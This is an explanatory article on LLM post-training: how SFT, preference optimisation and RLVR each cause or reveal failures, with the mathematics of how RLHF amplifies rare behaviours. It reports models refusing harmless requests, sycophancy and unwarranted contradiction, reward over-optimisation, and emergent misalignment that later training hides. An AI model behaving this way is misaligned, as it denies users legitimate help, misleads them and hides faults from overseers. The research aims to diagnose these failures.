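# Supervised fine-tuning versus reinforcement learning from human feedback: which failures each training stage can and cannot reveal

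## What the two training stages do

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. Developers train such a model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), pretraining took about 47 days and everything after it took about nine. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has had little practice at doing what a user asks.

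The later stages, together called post-training, supply that practice. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give high probability to example answers. Preference optimisation then pushes it towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate above others. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a final answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes SFT as teaching form, preference optimisation as teaching taste and RLVR as teaching judgement.

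All these stages change the same set of parameters, and developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each one. The SFT checkpoint is therefore a different model from the one the public will use. How well its test results predict the released model's behavior depends on how the later stages change its answers.

Before learning from comparisons was used for chatbots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The method was meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as a simulated robot's backflip, which took about an hour of human feedback to train. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020)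 applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a model already trained with SFT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended it to a wide range of instructions and produced InstructGPT, whose sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs prompts paired with good answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write answers and used roughly 13,000 prompts. Today, another model often writes the answers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Amazon post-training recipe, used nine million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers written by other language models.

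For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises the negative log-likelihood:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ for the part of the example answer before token $t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the example. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy. A language model counts as a policy because it assigns a probability to every answer to a prompt. A token to which the model assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 0.01 adds 4.6, so training corrects the model most strongly where it gave the demonstrator's choice a low probability.

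In that formula, the probability of each token is conditioned on text the demonstrator wrote. In use, the model must instead continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, that supervision on outside text may fail to correct errors that arise only when the model continues from its own. Another problem, raised by Stiennon and colleagues, is that likelihood treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike, because each is just a token that differs from the example. The same loss also rewards the model for imitating poor demonstrations.

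### Preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a reward model, which gives an answer a score meant to predict human preference. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed its last layer and trained it to output one number for each prompt and answer. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs. The loss on a pair is

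$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability: a gap of 0 predicts an even split among labellers, and a gap of 2 predicts that 88% of them will prefer the higher-scoring answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Only gaps count, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

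The reward model is an imprecise measure of human preferences. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate of agreement among labellers, but that rate was not high. The reward model's scores will also not reflect anything the labellers habitually overlook.

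The second step of RLHF trains the language model itself to score highly:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. The inner average is over answers $y$ that the model in training has just written. The main difference from SFT is that the formula uses no demonstrator's answers. $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen SFT checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from that checkpoint, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x))$ over the new model's answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, which subtracts $2.3\lambda$ from its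 reward.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting point, and therefore how much the probability of a rare answer can rise. (Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues write β for this weight, while some other papers use β for its inverse.) Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

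In a training step, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs an additional network to estimate the expected score. Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network and instead compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

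Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reaches the same objective from pairs of answers. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective implies a reward for every answer, namely $\lambda$ times the log of how much likelier the answer has become since SFT, plus a term that depends only on the prompt; put into the Bradley–Terry loss, that term cancels, and what remains trains the language model directly, with no separate reward model:

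$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO and RLHF are equivalent at the optimum, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026) argue in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO overfits more easily than PPO because nothing in DPO enforces the KL constraint during training. The methods also differ in where the answers come from. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing both answers in a pair from the SFT model, but DPO trains on a fixed dataset, which may contain other models' answers. Chang and colleagues chose RLHF over DPO because they wanted the reward to apply to answers their own model was producing at the time.

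The RLVR objective has the same form as the RLHF objective, but a check of the answer replaces the learned score. *DéjàQ* (2026) defines it as a reward of 1 for a verified answer and 0 for any other, minus the same kind of KL penalty. Some developers set the penalty to zero. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, so nothing in that stage's objective penalized the model for moving away from its earlier checkpoint.

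### One prompt through both stages

Stiennon and colleagues print a short Reddit post with three summaries. In the post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is going on his first date the next day. He and a woman he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, but the weather is too poor for swimming. In the human summary, he is terrified and asks what to bring. The SFT model's summary mentions the woman he met a few days ago, the beach and the request for advice, but leaves out that this is his first date. The summary from the model trained on human feedback includes that detail, as well as the cycling and his nervousness.

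Suppose this post were in the training data and the SFT model had a habit of adding plausible plans, so that one in fifty of its summaries said the couple would go swimming. During SFT, the post comes with only the human summary. Training raises the probability of that summary token by token and, as a side effect, slightly lowers the probability of everything else, including the swimming. Nothing in the data marks the swimming as wrong, because the model never wrote a summary for anyone to judge.

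Under RLHF the model writes its own summaries of the post, and eventually one will falsely say that the couple swam. If the labellers caught such inventions when comparing summaries, the reward model will probably score this one low, and training will make the error rarer. If they read quickly and liked the vivid detail, the reward model will score it high, and training will make the error more common. DPO acts directly on this error only if a summary in its preference pairs contains it, and the effect depends on whether that summary was preferred or rejected.

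Unlike SFT, preference optimisation has a judge assess the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. But the judge returns only a score or a choice, with no explanation, and a mistake that the judge misses is not penalised.

### What a released model has been through in 2026

The most common textbook order is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes these three as the typical ingredients of a modern recipe. Olmo 3 follows that order, as did its predecessor OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), which adopted it from the earlier Tülu 3 recipe. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoint from every stage, along with RL-Zero, a variant that goes straight from pretraining to RLVR. These releases make the Olmo 3 family unusually useful for working out what each stage changed.

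Other developers arrange the stages differently. Apertus 1.5 goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). The Rufus-Air recipe has eight stages, beginning with SFT and ending with RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, and they wanted to expose the model to it as briefly as possible. They used a public reward model instead of collecting new human judgements. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), human preference is one of several rewards in a single mixed stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves out RLHF on the grounds that a program can check the answer to every prompt in its training set.

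Other recipes train several specialist models and merge them, so the final model does not come from a single line of checkpoints. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a final model trained to match their token probabilities on text that the final model generates. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same method, called on-policy distillation, to merge twelve specialists. A fault in the final model could have come from any of the specialists, so there is no one obvious SFT checkpoint to test. Even in Olmo 3, "the SFT checkpoint" is ambiguous, because the SFT run for the conversational model starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint.

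### Causing a failure and revealing it

A stage causes a failure if changing only that stage's data or objective would have prevented it. A stage reveals a failure if a tester can find it in the resulting checkpoint using realistic prompts and a practical number of answers.

The stage that causes a failure is often not the stage that reveals it. Suppose the pretraining text repeatedly gave an outdated dose for a medicine. The pretrained model mostly continues documents, and few testers would think to look for the dose there. After SFT the model answers questions, so the error from pretraining appears when someone asks about the medicine. A failure can also have two causes. If SFT leaves a bad habit in one answer in a thousand and preference optimisation makes it more common, changing either stage alone might have prevented the failure.

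Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the pretrained GPT-3. Post-training cut this rate by about half, but comparing only the start and end of training cannot show whether SFT or RLHF was responsible.

A score from one checkpoint does not reliably carry over to the next. Rufus-Air scored 55.8 on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, just after the stage meant to improve instruction following. The released model scored 65.8 after four more stages, none of them aimed at that test. As a rough guide to the noise, two evaluation runs of the released model on the same mathematics contest gave 90.0 and 88.3, so the ten-point change is probably real. This change was an improvement, but Chang and colleagues warn that their ordering of the stages does not protect earlier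 gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters.

A released model's failures fall into three classes, depending on how they appeared in the SFT checkpoint. An assistant that people ask for recipes can illustrate these classes.

- An **inherited** failure was already common there. The example answers gave every quantity in American cups, the SFT model does the same even for users in France, and so does the released model.
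- An **amplified** failure was rare there and is common later. One SFT answer in 300 ends with a paragraph on the history of the dish. The people comparing answers liked that touch, and now most recipes have one, wanted or not.
- A **new** failure did not turn up there under realistic sampling. Testers read 10,000 answers from the SFT model and in none of them did the assistant mention having cooked the dish. The released model regularly says that it made this for friends last weekend.

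An ordinary test of the SFT checkpoint will reveal the failure in the cups example. Testers will probably miss the failure in the history lesson or record it as a curiosity, and the test cannot reveal the one in the imaginary dinner party.

The distinction between amplified and new behaviour is not sharp, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero. "New" can only mean "not found in this many answers to these prompts". Zhao and colleagues handle this difficulty with a threshold. They define a model's effective support as the behaviour it produces with more than some small frequency, and they distinguish training that adds behaviour to that set from training that shifts probability within it. The tester chooses the threshold. A test of 200 answers will miss a habit that appears in one answer in a thousand about four times in five. That tester would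 then count the habit as new, while a colleague who had read 10,000 answers would count it as amplified.

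## Failures that supervised fine-tuning produces and shows

SFT trains a model to write what a demonstrator wrote, whether or not the model has the knowledge or skill the demonstrator relied on. This causes several faults, most of which are common enough at the SFT checkpoint to show up in an ordinary test. Later training nearly removes some of them but barely reduces others.

### Facts the model does not know

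Suppose an example answer places the small town of Benedict in Hubbard County, and the pretrained model has no information about the town. SFT still raises the probability of that answer. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to give definite answers to similar questions even when it lacks the information. Researchers had suspected for some years that this causes hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) before Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

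They used a pretrained Google model, PaLM 2-S, and short factual questions. To check whether the model already knew an answer, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. If none of the 170 answers was right, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

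The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and up to then they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them. With a dataset of half known and half unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. With only unknown facts, accuracy fell even on questions that the pretrained model had reliably got right, from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple regression described the pattern well:

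$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of examples of each kind that the model has learned so far. Learning the unknown half of a dataset therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points, close to the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from training, but by less (3.0 instead of 8.3).

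When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", further training no longer lowered accuracy. The model answered a little over half of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whether training stopped early or continued.

That experiment used a single model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the fine-tuning data contained no unknown facts.

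Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of guessing is the main reason. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If guessing were the main reason, both kinds of name should do similar damage, since the model knows neither kind of place. But a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. Apparently the new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. A penalty for moving away from the model's own earlier predictions cut the 15-point loss to about 2. The KL penalty in RLHF works similarly, but it ties the model to the SFT checkpoint, which has already lost accuracy.

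I would not drop the guessing explanation on this evidence, though.

Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, but a habit of guessing would show mainly on questions it could not answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested for that habit in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in a real instruction dataset into separate claims and quizzed the pretrained model, Qwen 3 4B, on each one. Then they built three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals (302) but different shares of claims the model already knew, and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people.

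The model trained only on known claims declined 214 of the 500 requests, and Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. With half the claims unknown, the model declined 13 requests and the supported share was 39.5%. With all of them unknown, the figures were 4 and 39.1%. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, so the other training answers probably caused the difference in how often they declined, which fits the guessing explanation. Going from no known claims to half made almost no difference, so the linear relationship from the 2024 regression does not seem to hold for long answers. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and the training answers differed somewhat in how many claims they contained.

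Becker and colleagues put the same 500 requests to the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The last column below follows from their counts.

| Checkpoint | Biographies declined | Claims supported in the rest | Unsupported claims per biography written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 9 | 30.7% | about 21 |
| DPO | 200 | 45.7% | about 21 |
| RLVR | 229 | 51.8% | about 17 |

Most of the improvement came from the model declining to write biographies. When the DPO model wrote one, it made about as many unsupported claims as the SFT model had, in a longer text. On a second test, with a wider range of subjects and few refusals, the share of supported claims barely changed, at 77.9% after SFT, 76.6% after DPO and 78.5% after RLVR. Unsupported claims are easy to see in the SFT checkpoint's output, and the later stages reduce them mainly where they teach the model to decline.

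### Style without ability

Copying a stronger model creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the stronger model's answers contain many facts that the weaker one lacks. In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tried this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion parameters and nearly 90,000 examples, mostly conversations that users had posted online.

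Crowd workers compared the imitation model's answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of them as equal or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15% after being trained to imitate ChatGPT, down from 20% before. ChatGPT scored 31%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content entirely wrong.

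The model learned the style from little data. With the smallest of three training sets, GPT-4 judged 99% of its answers authoritative in tone, compared with 57% for the pretrained model. A model can write in this tone and still assign well-calibrated probabilities. Knowledge improved only where the training examples covered it. After training on about 6,000 synthetic questions modelled on Natural Questions, the same 13-billion-parameter model scored 27%.

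Current SFT datasets, such as the one for Rufus-Air, can be a hundred times larger, so the gap may be a different size now than it was in 2023. The lesson about testing is more useful today. Two tests of the same checkpoint gave opposite results, and only the one that checked facts exposed the fault.

Gudibande and colleagues ran no later training stage. Preference optimisation seems unlikely to fix the fault if its judges resemble those crowd workers, because they would reward the confident wrong answers. RLVR has a better chance, at least on questions with checkable answers.

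### Drift and repetition loops

A model fine-tuned on flawless examples can still fail in use, because it has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake on one token in a thousand, it will get through 5,000 tokens of reasoning without a mistake less than 1% of the time. After a mistake, it is continuing text unlike its examples, so it may drift away from the question or start to repeat itself. Each repetition makes the next more likely, sometimes until the answer reaches its length limit.

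The Jais Team measured such loops after every training stage of *Jais 3* (2026), a family of six Arabic-centred models. They sampled 9,183 answers from each checkpoint and counted an answer as looping if it repeated a passage at least four times in a row. The table gives the percentage of looping answers for three of the models and the average for all six.

| Model size (parameters) | Before SFT | After SFT | After FTPO | After RLVR |
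| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 billion | 16.5 | 31.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 billion | 10.3 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 375 billion | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Average of six | 8.2 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The loops existed before SFT, but SFT made them more common in every model. The training loss did not reflect this increase because it covers only the demonstrators' text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 0.72 to 0.64 during SFT.

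The team then added a training stage, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), to fix only this fault. Each SFT model answered prompts until it had produced thousands of loops. FTPO treated the token that began the first repetition as the rejected choice, and other tokens to which the model had given a reasonable probability at that point as the preferred ones. Training on around 11,000 of these cases per model cut the average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. A penalty on changes to all other tokens' scores kept the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

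RLVR lowered the rate further. Its rewards also discouraged loops, because mathematics and code answers that reached the length limit received no reward, and instruction-following answers lost reward for repetition.

The number of loops a tester finds depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of answers at a temperature of 0.1 and in 7.7% at 0.6. The team recommends 0.7 or 1.0 for normal use, so a test at those settings would have made the SFT checkpoint look less prone to looping.

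### Accidental associations

Developers know that loops occur and can look for them, but they are less likely to look for habits that come from coincidences in the training data. An SFT dataset usually combines many smaller ones, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour, and the prompts in each often share features unrelated to its purpose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models pick up such features as cues.

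Murray and colleagues' clearest cases come from Tülu 3, whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of the uses in a single coding dataset, and the finished model sometimes answers a formally worded question about language with code. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers use sympy, a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output and often got it wrong.

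Commercial models behave in similar ways, though their training data is private, so outsiders can't trace the cause. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The wording of the question matters a great deal, as Haiku rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials but "2+5=7?" in none.

To find more cases, Murray and colleagues built a search tool. Given a description of an unwanted behaviour, it generates prompts from combinations of features and concentrates on the combinations that work best. Out of 75 prompts that the search ended with for each behaviour, these percentages succeeded:

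| Model | Needless code | Unwarranted contradiction | Refusal of a harmless request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |

These success rates come from a search designed to cause failures, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one. However, most of the behaviours did not depend on a prompt's exact wording. They still appeared in tens of per cent of answers when Murray and colleagues rephrased each of the best prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version.

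Murray and colleagues also tested the link to the training data directly. One dataset in Tülu 3 teaches the model to push back against users, partly to counter sycophancy, which can already be present after SFT. About 250 of its examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The finished model also denied true claims, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They retrained the model with different numbers of these corrections, and with added examples that confirmed true claims. Using fewer corrections or more confirmations reduced the false denials, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

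Later training did not reliably remove such habits. Murray and colleagues compared the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 for three of these habits, including a tendency to give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The habits grew stronger at some steps and weaker at others, generally without disappearing, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen. The invented sympy output persisted even after RLVR on mathematics, which gives no reward for wrong answers. Developers can therefore test the SFT checkpoint to find an association and help trace it to its source, but they cannot tell from that test how strong the association will be in the released model.

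### Narrow data with broad effects

Sometimes the behaviour that spreads is much worse than anything in the examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The cause remains in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Later training can also hide the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained the insecure-code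 version of GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of the standard questions. At that rate a tester would need about a thousand answers to find a misaligned one, compared with about five at the original 20%. The rate was 0.41% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. The later training in this experiment was also SFT, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result after RLHF.

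## Why preference optimisation makes rare behaviour common

A habit that appears in one in fifty answers after SFT can appear in half of them after preference optimisation, even if nobody adds an example of it to the training data. This happens because the solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

### The solution of the RLHF objective

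For one prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Now take each answer's probability under the SFT model, multiply it by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescale:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

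$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ over the SFT model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives $r = \lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \lambda \log Z$. With that expression in place of $r$, the terms in $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ cancel and the objective becomes

$$\lambda \log Z(x) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

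Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ). If the SFT model gives two answers equally often and one scores 1 point more, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as common as the other with λ at 1, 7.4 times with λ at 0.5, and about 22,000 times with λ at 0.1. An answer whose probability was exactly zero stays at zero.

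### Which behaviours become more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this formula into a condition on behaviour. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Their first theorem gives the change in its rate on a prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\lambda}\big)$$

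(They write β for 1/λ.) $Z$ is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential of the reward under the starting model. The theorem holds whatever $g$ measures, so it applies to padding or false confidence as well as sycophancy.

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

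where $p$ is the behaviour's rate under the SFT model, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over answers that show it, and $m_0$ is the same average over the rest.

Suppose that 2% of the SFT model's answers to a prompt contain a flaw, such as an invented detail that makes a story more vivid. The reward model scores every flawed answer 2 points higher than every sound one, which means that labellers choose the flawed answer 88% of the time. With λ at 0.5, $m_1$ is $e^{2/0.5} = e^4$, or about 55, times $m_0$. The odds of the flaw (its rate divided by the rate of sound answers) start at 0.02/0.98, or 0.020. Training multiplies these odds by about 55, to 1.11, which is a rate of 53%. A flaw that starts at 0.1% rises to about 5%.

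The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ, with the gap still at 2 points.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | From 2% | From 0.1% | From one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.7 | 5.3% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 13% | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 53% | 5.2% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 98% | 75% | 0.3% |

The odds grow by the same factor whatever the starting rate, but the change in the rate also depends on $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always shows the behaviour. At a starting rate of one in a million there are hardly any flawed answers to multiply, and at 98% there are so few sound answers left to displace that a 55-fold rise in the odds adds only 2 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a model that is confident of a fact whatever the user believes. It almost never endorses the user's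 mistake, so a reward for agreement has almost no such answers to reinforce. How rare a behaviour must be for this to hold depends on λ, though, since in the bottom row of the table a flaw rises from 0.1% to 75%.

The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so applying it to an average rate over many prompts can give the wrong result. If the flaw occurs in 20% of answers to one prompt in ten and never on the others, its average rate is again 2%. With λ at 0.5, training raises the rate to 93% on the affected prompts and has no effect on the others. The new average is 9%, not the 53% that the formula gives for a rate of 2% on every prompt.

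Treating reward as constant within each group is a simplification, because labellers like some flawed answers and reject others. Suppose they choose each of nine flawed answers in ten over sound answers 60% of the time, but notice the flaw in the tenth and reject it 99.5% of the time. The average reward of flawed answers is then 0.16 points below that of sound ones. With λ at 10, the flaw becomes very slightly rarer. With λ at 0.5, it doubles from 2% to 4%, because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the weight. Subtle cases of the flaw more than double, which outweighs the disappearance of the glaring ones.

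Shapira and colleagues prove that the average gap determines the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. They also show that if the reward model reproduces the labellers' choice probabilities exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds of labellers picking a flawed answer over a sound one. In the example, labellers narrowly prefer the flawed answer in most pairs, but they reject it so strongly in a few that the average is negative. A developer who counts only how often labellers prefer each kind of answer would get the sign wrong.

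### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also use the reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the SFT model's answers that score no higher than $y$. For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour's rate is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\!\big(g,\; U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

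Choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates uses the reward's rank instead of its exponential, so an answer that wins by a hundredth of a point gains as much as one that wins by ten points. If every flawed answer outscores every sound one, the chosen answer is flawed whenever at least one candidate is. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the probability that a single candidate is flawed. A flaw that starts at 2% reaches 28% with 16 candidates and 53% with 37. One that starts at 0.1% reaches only 1.6% with 16 candidates.

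Best-of-N sampling can make a behaviour at most N times as common, whereas RLHF with a small λ has no such limit. The two methods tend to change a behaviour's frequency in the same direction. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the average reward gap predicted whether best-of-N would make sycophancy more or less common.

### Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward

Reward models also make mistakes that no labeller made, and the exponential magnifies those too. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point and λ is 0.5, the answer's frequency relative to correctly scored answers will be 7.4 times what it should be. Stronger optimisation therefore favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

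In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the standard of true quality, because human ratings of so many answers would have been too expensive. They called it the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised SFT models against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

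Two formulas describe the gold score well. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Here β describes how fast the gain erodes and is unrelated to the KL penalty weight. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi gives the best-of-N form for both methods. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Under the second, it disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

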